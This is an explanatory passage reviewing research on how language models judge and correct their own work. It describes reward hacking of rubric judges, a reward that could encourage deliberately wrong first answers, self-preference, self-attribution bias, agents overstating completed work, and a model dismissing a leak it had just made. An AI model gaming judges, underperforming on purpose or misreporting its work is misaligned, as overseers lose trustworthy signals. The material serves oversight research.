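| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Training the model to imitate examples of corrections failed for two reasons. First, the examples contained mistakes that the model made before training. Its mistakes changed as it trained, so it became better at correcting the old ones but worse at correcting the new ones, a problem known as distribution shift. Second, the model could match many of the examples by barely changing its first answer. In the most extreme case, its revisions didn't fix any wrong answers or spoil any correct ones.

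Ordinary reinforcement learning deals with distribution shift, because the model practises on its current mistakes. But it doesn't stop the model from simply repeating its first answer, because on the training problems, a model that gives its best answer and then repeats it can score as well as one that has learned to correct mistakes.

SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, the researchers rewarded only the second answer and penalised any drift in the first, which taught the model to treat the two attempts differently. In the second stage, they rewarded both answers and added a bonus for progress:

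α × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong, and α sets the size of the bonus. The model gains α for correcting a wrong answer and loses α for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

Kumar and colleagues report that training improved self-correction by 15.6 points, but most of that gain came from preventing the model from making its answers worse. The untrained model lost 11.2 points on its second attempt, while the trained one gained 4.4. The trained model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers and changed about 2.3% of its right answers to wrong ones. By the formula in the previous section, those rates raise accuracy as long as fewer than about 86% of first answers are right. On HumanEval, a model trained on a different set of programming problems improved from 52.4% to 64.6% on its second attempt.

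In principle, a model could earn a higher reward by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. Kumar and colleagues suggest an α above 1, so a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α, which is more than the 2 earned by two right answers. This doesn't seem to have happened in maths, where first answers improved, but it shows that rewarding correction can also reward the initial mistake. The researchers trained only one round of correction, and the method needs problems with answers that software can check.

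### Scoring proofs and the complaints about them

A mathematical proof often has no final answer to check, and even a correct answer can rest on faulty reasoning. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek therefore had mathematicians score a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to those with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to those with fatal flaws. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and predict the mathematicians' score.

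Because the reward depended only on the score, a verifier could be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score even if the flaws it cited did not exist. The experts therefore also scored the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used these scores to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the cited flaws exist and justify the score. After they added the meta-verifier's assessment to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier's scores for proofs remained as accurate as before.

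The proof generator had a different weakness. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues trained it to assess its work more honestly with this reward:

*R* = *R*_format × (0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × *R*_self)

*R*_self = (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *R*_meta

The verifier gives the proof a score of *s*, and the generator gives its own proof a score of *s*′. *R*_format is 1 if the response has the required layout, and *R*_meta is the quality of the generator's analysis. With the right layout and a perfect analysis, the rewards work out as follows:

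| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A good proof always gets a higher reward than a bad one, but the generator gets more reward for admitting that a bad proof is bad than for denying it. Rewarding such admissions is a narrower aim than training a model to report its own misconduct. The formula also doesn't teach calibration. If the generator estimates that its proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, it maximizes its expected reward by claiming a score of 1, assuming that its analysis would be equally good either way.

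The formula also defines honesty as agreement with the verifier, so the generator gets a lower reward for reporting a real flaw that the verifier missed than for omitting it.

People first scored both proofs and analyses of proofs, but an automated process replaced them in the last two rounds of training. In those rounds, the verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verification step confirmed or rejected its reports of flaws. A proof with enough confirmed reports received the lowest score that any analysis had given it, and a proof with none received a 1. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if the verifier consistently misses some kind of flaw, proofs with that flaw enter its training data as correct, which makes it harder to train the verifier to detect the flaw.

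Human experts graded the final competition proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's judgement. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. To get these results, the system started each problem with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds.

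### How models exploit a judge

Reward hacking means raising the score that training rewards without doing the task better. The chatbot's stock reassurances in Constitutional AI are an early example. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it by splitting a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + random noise

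Hacking occurs when training raises the average bias while true quality stays the same or falls. In practice, nobody can observe bias and quality separately, so the researchers planted a bias of their own. One judge scored answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A second judge added a bonus if the answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, after 68 to 478 training steps. Ordinary training raised the model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

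Judges have many flaws that nobody planted. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and compared the judge's verdicts with those of three much stronger models. The weak judge's scores kept rising while the stronger judges' scores levelled off. In training on medical questions, the stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met early on, and 65% by the end. The weak judge typically erred by accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or by giving credit for a point the answer never stated.

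With a better judge, gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. But a rubric can leave things out. Even with the better judge, strong models rated the trained model's answers higher when they used the rubric, but rated the original model's answers higher when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model covered more of the rubric's points but was less accurate and less concise.

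A more accurate judge can also be easier to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on maths problems with judges that sometimes accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit a 97.9%-accurate judge in all three runs, but a related 93.3%-accurate judge in only one.

A model can learn a trick only if it tries the trick and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply how often the model tries a trick by how often the trick fools the judge. If a model writes 256 answers at each training step, a trick that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. A trick that appears in 0.5% and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about once. In all 12 main runs with hacking, the model first exploited the trick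 with the highest product. In only six was that also the trick with the highest false approval rate. A developer who measures only the judge's false approvals may therefore fix the wrong flaw.

Hacking occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and rewards each according to how its score differs from the others. If an answer that uses a trick is the only one approved, it counts about seven times as much as it would if seven of the eight had passed. This is worrying because developers most need self-judgement on problems that are hard to solve or check. However, the researchers had to teach the model the tricks beforehand. The original model used them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and no hacking appeared within 300 steps when the researchers skipped that preparation.

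A system can learn to exploit a judge without changes to a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt to improve its score from a judge. The system detected that the judge favoured certain keywords and made the agent wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of them. The developers had tuned the judge until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories, but it matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

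Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) changes the target by leaving out some of the criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts. Other researchers train models through debate, so that an opponent has a reason to point out the trick.

### Models that write their own criteria

A fixed rubric also becomes less useful as the model improves, because a criterion that every answer meets no longer separates good answers from bad ones. Several 2026 projects therefore have models write new criteria during training.

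In *EvoRubric*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to answer questions and to write criteria for judging the answers. For each question, the model wrote eight answers and four sets of additional criteria. It earned a reward for criteria that were valid, distinguished between the answers, and ranked them much as the other sets did. A frozen copy of the original model decided which criteria were valid, and a larger frozen model, gpt-oss-120b, applied them.

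The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 56.3 on five tests of medical, writing and science questions, compared with 52.9 when trained with a fixed rubric and 48.3 without training. When human annotators inspected the criteria for 20 medical questions, they found 5% invalid with the frozen copy as a check and 39% without it. Without this check, the model also scored lower on one medical test than it had before training.

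Human preferences were less clear. Annotators compared EvoRubric's answers to 50 medical questions with those of a model trained with criteria from GPT-4.1. They preferred EvoRubric's answers in 24 cases (48%) and the other model's in 19 (38%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agreement between sets of criteria doesn't show that they are right either, since the same model wrote them all and may repeat the same misconception.

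Other designs keep more outside evidence. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) rewards a model for criteria that tend to accompany correct final answers. This tests the criteria independently, but only on questions with known answers.

Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, tested a model-written evaluator without any training. Their system, SelfSuite, is for agents that aren't told whether they succeeded at a task. Before it starts, the model reads the policies and tool descriptions and writes one to three judges, each with its own instructions. The system then freezes them. After each task, the judges check both the agent's account of its work and the resulting state of the database or application. If they reject the work, the agent tries once more with their feedback, and the second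 attempt replaces the first only if it passes or scores clearly higher. The agent also saves lessons for later tasks.

The researchers tested GPT-5.5 on simulated customer service and on tasks in simulated apps. In the main comparison, SelfSuite succeeded 6 percentage points more often than the plain agent, although the 95% confidence interval narrowly included zero. In a second set of runs, the gain was 7.8 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Removing SelfSuite's second attempt also lowered the success rate by 7.8 points, so the second attempt may account for nearly all of the benefit. The plain agent had only one attempt per task.

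SelfSuite's judges were too strict, unlike the command-line agents described earlier, which were too lenient with their own work. In four single runs, the judges passed between 6% and 64% of tasks, while the agent succeeded at 66% to 90%. This strictness did little harm because a rejection only led to another attempt. It could do more harm if the judgements were used as a training signal, because they would penalise much correct work.

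Asgari and colleagues also simulated an expert who labels ten tasks before the agent starts work. Adjusting the judges with these labels was associated with a further gain of 2 points. But most of this gain came from the app tasks, where the labels had not changed the judges, so it is weak evidence that the expert's corrections helped.

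## Bias and overconfidence in judging one's own work

SelfSuite's judges were unusually strict. Researchers more often find that models are too lenient with their own work, and they have measured this leniency in four ways:

| Effect | What researchers compare | Sign of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | A model's own text and another author's text of similar quality | The model chooses its own text too often |
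| Self-attribution bias | Ratings of one action when it appears to be the model's own and when it doesn't | The rating is more favourable when the action appears to be its own |
| Self-correction blind spot | One error placed in the model's reply or in the user's message | The model corrects the error only in the user's message |
| Overconfidence | Predicted success and actual success | The prediction is higher |

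A model can show one of these effects without the others. For example, a model that overrates every patch by the same amount, regardless of who wrote it, is overconfident but has no self-preference.

### Choosing between texts

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles. Each model then chose the better of two unlabelled summaries, one its own and the other by a person or another model. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because swapping the summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%.

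All three models favoured their own summaries. This suggests some bias even if nobody knows which summaries were better, because when two models compare the same pair and each picks its own, at least one is wrong. The researchers suspected the models favoured their own summaries because they recognised them. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, and the other two models exceeded 90% after training on 500 articles. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them. When the researchers swapped the authorship labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary wrongly labelled as theirs, but only on one of the two sets of articles.

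Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't controlled for quality, so a model may sometimes have preferred its own summary because it was better. Later studies therefore counted only cases in which the model's own answer was worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this isn't enough, because a model that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to judge the answers, and will then often choose its own wrong answer by chance.

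They repeated four earlier studies and added a control, in which another model's wrong answer took the place of the judge's own. They then measured self-preference as

chance of choosing its own wrong answer − chance of choosing another model's wrong answer.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The larger Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average of 65.4%, which was 23.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. In a rerun of the summary tests, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones.

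On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. But this average counts a bias that turned negative as a reduction of more than 100%, so some models keep more of their bias than the average suggests. The remaining bias tends to be greater in larger models, which people are also more likely to use as judges. Some developers now test their own models for self-preference before release.

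*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also found little self-preference in newer models once quality was controlled. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 of 200 ready-made story elements, so they couldn't recognise their own writing style. The models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven gave their own selections a higher average score, but this was often justified. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the rest, and nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. After the researchers controlled for quality and for each judge's strictness, the average advantage was 0.18 points. It fell to nearly zero when they excluded two judges that gave almost every selection similar scores.

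### Rating one's own actions

Khullar and colleagues had a model rate code patches and measured how well its ratings separated working patches from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.99 when the patches appeared in a fresh context, 0.92 when they appeared in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated them in one response. It fell mainly because the model rated wrong patches higher, while its ratings of working patches changed less. Across ten models and several kinds of task, models generally rated an action more favourably when it appeared to be their own.

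The bias also affected judgements of safety. In one test with insecure patches, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that appeared to be its own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Such extreme reversals were uncommon, but five to ten times as frequent as reversals in the other direction. Letting a model reason for longer before it answered didn't consistently reduce the bias.

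Telling the model who wrote a patch mattered much less. In a fresh context, Khullar and colleagues told models that a patch was their own, told them that it came from another model, or left the author unstated. A model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. When Chae and colleagues tested story ideas, the label "your own selection" raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with "another language model", regardless of who had made the selection. That is about as large a share of the scale as half a point out of ten. The effect looks weaker in Khullar and colleagues' study mainly because they compared it with the much larger shifts they got by moving the patch. Labels may also matter more for story ideas, which have no correct score. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test with research proposals, the label raised overall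 scores by only about 0.2 points out of 10 and slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

Developers often test a checker on a fixed set of saved examples, which other models or people may have written. Such a test can miss self-attribution bias, because the bias is strongest when the model actually wrote what it is rating. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, AUROC was 0.99 even in the two formats that presented the patches as Claude's own. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in those formats, AUROC was 0.92 and 0.89. A developer who tested the formats only on another model's patches would see no problem, and might choose an approval threshold that lets through too many wrong patches in real use.

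The cause is still unclear. The follow-up question alone is unlikely to explain the higher ratings, because Claude should then have overrated GPT-5's patches too. The experiments used short exchanges, so they don't show how strong the bias is after an agent has worked for hours.

### Missing errors in one's own reply

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it never reconsiders the wrong one. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In one example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. One model corrected the error in the user's message but left it uncorrected in its own reply.

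Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

The blind spot is the percentage drop in how often a model reaches the right answer when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error and 30% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 50%. The average was 64.5% across 14 models that hadn't been trained to reason at length. The errors ranged from trivial questions answered wrongly to mistakes in long mathematical solutions.

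Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the blind spot on average, so the models could often correct the error but didn't start doing so on their own. Tsui attributes this to training data. In the ordinary collections of training examples he examined, the typical answer contained no words such as "wait" or "however", whereas in two large collections written by reasoning models, it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. After he trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from a reasoning collection, its blind spot on altered school maths problems fell from 97% to 35%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which is consistent with the experiments by Silver and colleagues, where such models could recover from inserted errors.

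But the comparison changes more than the apparent author. Having to respond to a user's wrong answer already invites the model to assess it, while continuing its own reply does not. Tsui notes that the design can't separate these influences, and he attributes the effect to the error's position in the conversation rather than to authorship.

Tests with inserted errors may also overstate how much the blind spot matters in practice. Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this as a minimum for the share of errors that the models were capable of catching. Some of these catches may come just from having a second try, since he had selected errors that the models missed the first time.

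The blind spot and self-attribution bias probably need different remedies. Training models to reason nearly eliminates the blind spot, but reasoning models still overrated their own actions in the experiments by Khullar and colleagues.

### Predicting success

In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), models answered questions and then estimated the probability that each answer was true. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, the largest model's estimates were reasonably well calibrated, and the answers it rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall. Without examples, its estimates were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%.

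Models of every size could more easily judge answers from smaller models. This is a problem for self-checking, because a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to detect even for an equally strong judge. Showing a model several of its own attempts at a question helped, at least when the answers were short. The attempts may have drawn its attention to other possible answers.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would answer it correctly. A model trained only on trivia questions achieved an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a test of completing passages of text. Training on several kinds of task, including passage completion, raised the passage-completion score to 0.85. On unfamiliar tasks, the predicted chances of a correct answer were mostly too low.

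Agents tend to make the opposite mistake. Kaddour and colleagues gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large changes to real software. Copies of each model estimated its chance of success before, during and after the work. The copy that reviewed the finished patch worked in a fresh context and could read and search the code but not run it.

| Model | Actual success | Success predicted by the reviewer | AUROC before the work | AUROC of the reviewer | AUROC when told to find bugs |
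|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The overconfidence is too large to be due to chance, but the AUROC figures are much less certain. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the 95% confidence interval is 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT's reviewer and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude's. Both intervals include 0.5, so the reviewers may have done no better than guessing. Estimates made before the work were better than those made after it for all three models, but the sample is too small to establish that this difference is real.

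Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes the reviewer more confident. In one task, the main risk was that the agent wouldn't know the exact name of a browser setting. The copy that saw only the task identified this risk and estimated a 45% chance of success. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of its runs, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 17%, well below its actual success rate. When the same model reviewed the finished patches, it estimated 61%. A model can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic about the same work, depending on how much of the work it can see.

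Newer agents still overstate their results. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents to a specification, both the builders and the agents they built claimed to have completed work when their own records contradicted the claim.

### Why fresh-context reviewers did well in one study and badly in the other

A fresh context gave reviewers an AUROC of 0.99 in the study by Khullar and colleagues and between 0.51 and 0.58 in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. The studies differ in several ways:

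| | Khullar and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work under review | A patch written in a single pass | A patch from an agent run of up to about 15 minutes |
| Tasks | SWE-bench issues that a weaker model had failed to fix | SWE-bench Pro tasks, averaging 107 changed lines in about four files |
| Correct verdict | The benchmark's tests | The benchmark's tests |
| Reviewer's tools | None; it rated the patch as text | Reading and searching the code, but not running it |

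Tools can't explain the gap, because the reviewers with more access did worse. Neither group could run the code, so the extra access provided more to read but no test results.

Faulty tests may explain part of the apparent overconfidence. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, and *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Some tests require a class name that isn't given in the task. A reviewer who approves a good patch that fails such a test would appear to be wrong.

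A rough calculation shows how much faulty tests could matter. If 30 of GPT's 65 failed patches were actually right, a perfect reviewer would score them as highly as the 35 that passed. It would rank every passing patch above the other 35 failures and tie it with these 30, giving a measured AUROC of (35 + 15) / 65, or 0.77. Even on this generous assumption, faulty tests would account for only a little over half of the gap between 0.99 and 0.58.

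The rest probably comes from the tasks. A single-pass patch can fail in obvious ways, such as by omitting half of the fix. An agent that has spent 15 minutes on a task has usually fixed such errors, and the remaining ones may depend on a file the patch never touches. This would also fit Kadavath and colleagues' finding that stronger models' mistakes are harder to judge.

The 0.99 figure may also not be typical of fresh-context review. SWE-bench is an older benchmark, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that a selected part of it has underspecified tests, which models are more likely to pass if they saw the problems in training. A reviewer that remembers the published fix could recognise a matching patch without working out whether it is correct. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Khullar and colleagues summarised their results, also pointed out that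 most judges scored GPT-5's patches no higher than those of the much weaker GPT-5-nano. That would be surprising if the judges could reliably recognise correct code.

None of this undermines the main finding of Khullar and colleagues, because they compared ratings of the same patches in different positions. But a fresh context is unlikely to produce an AUROC near 0.99 on difficult work. When a reviewer can't run the code, its performance is probably closer to the results of Kaddour and colleagues and to the high false approval rates that Shen and colleagues measured.

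### What the remedies achieve

A fresh context is the most direct remedy for self-attribution bias, and Khullar and colleagues recommend it. It takes somewhat more computation than a follow-up question because the model has to process the material again. Leaving out who wrote the work is also sensible, given the label effect that Chae and colleagues found. But a fresh context only removes a source of bias and doesn't help the reviewer understand the code. It made almost no difference in Song's experiment with planted errors.

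Having a second model judge the work does not reliably reduce overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks. GPT gave Gemini's patches an average 51% chance of success, which was lower than Gemini's own estimate of 72% and closer to the actual success rate. But Gemini gave GPT's patches 91%, higher than GPT's own estimate of 74%. AUROC did not improve in either case. A second model may also share the first one's preferences. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family and models that behave similarly. The best argument for using a second model is that it may notice different errors, as in Song's experiment with mixed pairs of reviewers. Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. The three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study also predicted success or failure before the work began. They agreed on 87% of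 tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance, while the bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new information. The fix failed. Overall, this instruction reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points and roughly doubled the cost of a review.

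Lower estimates aren't necessarily better informed. GPT's fell by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 points for patches that failed, so the prompt lowered its estimates without making it better at telling the two apart. Gemini's fell by 5 points for working patches and 18 for failing ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. These differences suggest that Gemini and Claude found real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant. The prompt is worth trying with a new model, as long as the developer checks whether it lowers estimates more for bad work than for good.

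If the only problem is that estimates are too high, recalibration takes fewer resources. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT's estimates with Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past estimates and outcomes. This left an expected calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. Kadavath and colleagues used a simpler adjustment for a chatbot trained on human feedback. They divided the logarithms of its probabilities by 2.5 and converted the results back into probabilities that add up to one. With two options, this turns a confidence of 99% into 86%. The same divisor largely corrected the chatbot's calibration on three tests.

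Recalibration helps people decide how much to trust an agent's estimates. A person who sees "73%" may approve a patch too readily, especially since people tend to defer to AI judgements, while "35%" is a warning to look closely. But recalibration requires known outcomes from similar tasks, and the correction can become wrong when the agent or the work changes.

Recalibration doesn't change the order of the patches, so a developer can use one method to rank them and another to calibrate the estimates. Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of the estimates made before and after the work. This produced the best AUROC for GPT, 0.68, but the worst calibration. Platt scaling could then correct the calibration. With only 100 tasks, however, the improvement in AUROC may be due to chance.

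## Critic models that help a human reviewer

A person can use a well-calibrated estimate to decide how far to trust a piece of work, but not to learn what is wrong with it. A critic model can look for flaws and describe them, while a person decides which objections are right and judges the work.

Using a critic model to help a human reviewer makes sense if checking an objection is easier than finding it. A reviewer may need an hour to find a bug in a program, but only a minute to confirm it once the critic points to the line. The critic can then make some mistakes, because the reviewer can reject its false objections. There is good evidence that critics find flaws that people miss, but much weaker evidence that people reach better verdicts with a critic's help.

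### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text and to find flaws in such summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). In one example, the model has to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. The story's last words reveal that he is a character in the video game Minecraft.

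| Task | What the model writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | A summary | The story is set in a medieval kingdom |
| Detecting flaws | Whether the summary has a flaw | Yes |
| Criticising | A description of a flaw | The summary should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Judging a critique | Whether the critique is valid and helpful | Yes |
| Refining | A better summary | The story is set in a medieval kingdom in Minecraft |

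People wrote demonstrations of each task, and the models learned to imitate them. Each model learned all the tasks together, so it should have been able to use the same knowledge to critique summaries as to write them.

In the main experiment, paid reviewers listed as many flaws as they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the best model. Those with critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found at least one flaw in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% for reviewers working alone, and gave those summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

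Reviewers with critiques might also have reported more flaws because they accepted bad objections. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers found the deliberate flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The people who wrote the summaries judged 73% of the unassisted reviewers' objections valid, and 71% of the assisted reviewers'. The critiques therefore helped reviewers find more real flaws without making them much more likely to accept bad objections, although assisted reviewers still missed more than half of the deliberate flaws.

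The critiques may have helped partly by making up for skimming, since the researchers told reviewers to read only as much of the text as they needed. Finding more flaws also doesn't guarantee a better verdict. In an earlier experiment, people chose the better of two answers. Critiques written by other people made their choices significantly more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small enough to be due to chance.

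Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. The share of summaries in which reviewers found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest model to over 30% for the strongest. Larger models were still more likely to write a helpful critique when a summary had a flaw.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

A critic can help a person only with flaws that it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared how well models generate answers, discriminate between good and bad ones, and criticise them. To put these abilities on one scale, they had a model write two answers to each question and measured the quality of the answer they kept under three rules:

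- **Generating:** keep one of the answers at random.
- **Discriminating:** keep the answer that the model thinks is less likely to have a flaw.
- **Criticising:** have the model criticise both answers and a person judge the critiques, then keep the answer with the less serious valid criticism.

Suppose that, over 100 questions, the random rule keeps 50 good answers, criticising keeps 60 and discriminating keeps 65. The gap between generating and discriminating is then 15 answers, made up of 10 between generating and criticising and 5 between criticising and discriminating. The gap of 5 grows when the model rates an answer as probably flawed but its critique doesn't identify the flaw. For example, one of two summaries puts a meeting in March, but the text says May. The model gives this summary an 80% chance of having a flaw, but its critique mentions only the wording. A person who dismisses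 that criticism has no reason to prefer the other summary.

On the summarising task, models were better at detecting flawed answers than at describing the flaws. Larger models did better at both, but the gap was about the same at every size. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not express in critiques. This could be a problem in training, because if people reward every answer in which they and the critic find no flaw, a model can earn full reward for an answer that it rates as probably flawed.

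The gap doesn't prove that a model has noticed a particular mistake and left it out. The model might recognise the style of a careless writer, for example, and rate the summary as suspect without finding anything wrong. The result also varied by task, with discriminating ahead on logic puzzles and criticising ahead on addition and reading comprehension. Criticising has an advantage in this comparison because a person (or, on these simpler tasks, a program) discards the invalid critiques, while nobody corrects the model's estimates.

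### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based critic that OpenAI trained mainly to review code. Instead of imitating human critiques, CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of its own. Such ratings are hard to give, because a rater who doesn't know about a bug can't tell that a critique has missed it. The researchers solved this by having contractors insert the bugs:

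1. A contractor edited code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a review.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor compared several critiques of the altered code, rating whether they caught the bug, missed other serious problems, or invented any.
4. The researchers trained the critic by reinforcement learning, with a reward model that predicted the overall ratings.

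Raters agreed with one another more often when they had a known bug to look for. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

In one example, a user wanted code that would open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that files in another folder whose name starts the same way would also pass the check, which is a real security flaw. But it exaggerated other issues in the code.

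Longer critiques are more likely to mention the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

Raising the bonus produces longer critiques that catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms. The researchers didn't know which balance would lead to the best training data. For other uses, the best balance presumably depends on how harmful a missed bug is compared with wasting the reviewer's time.

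They then compared the critic with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. In the combined condition, the contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it, delete comments or add new ones. These are the results for bugs that had occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code:

| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Invented problems and nitpicks | Preferred to the person alone |
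|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest | – |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most | 62.8% |
| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between | 60.4% |

The person therefore improved on the critic by removing false alarms, not by finding more bugs. This fits the contractors' edits, which often deleted comments but less often added any. This still helped, because the team covered more problems than CriticGPT could at the same rate of false alarms. But when raters compared each kind of critique with one written by a person alone, without knowing the sources, they didn't favor the team's critiques any more than CriticGPT's.

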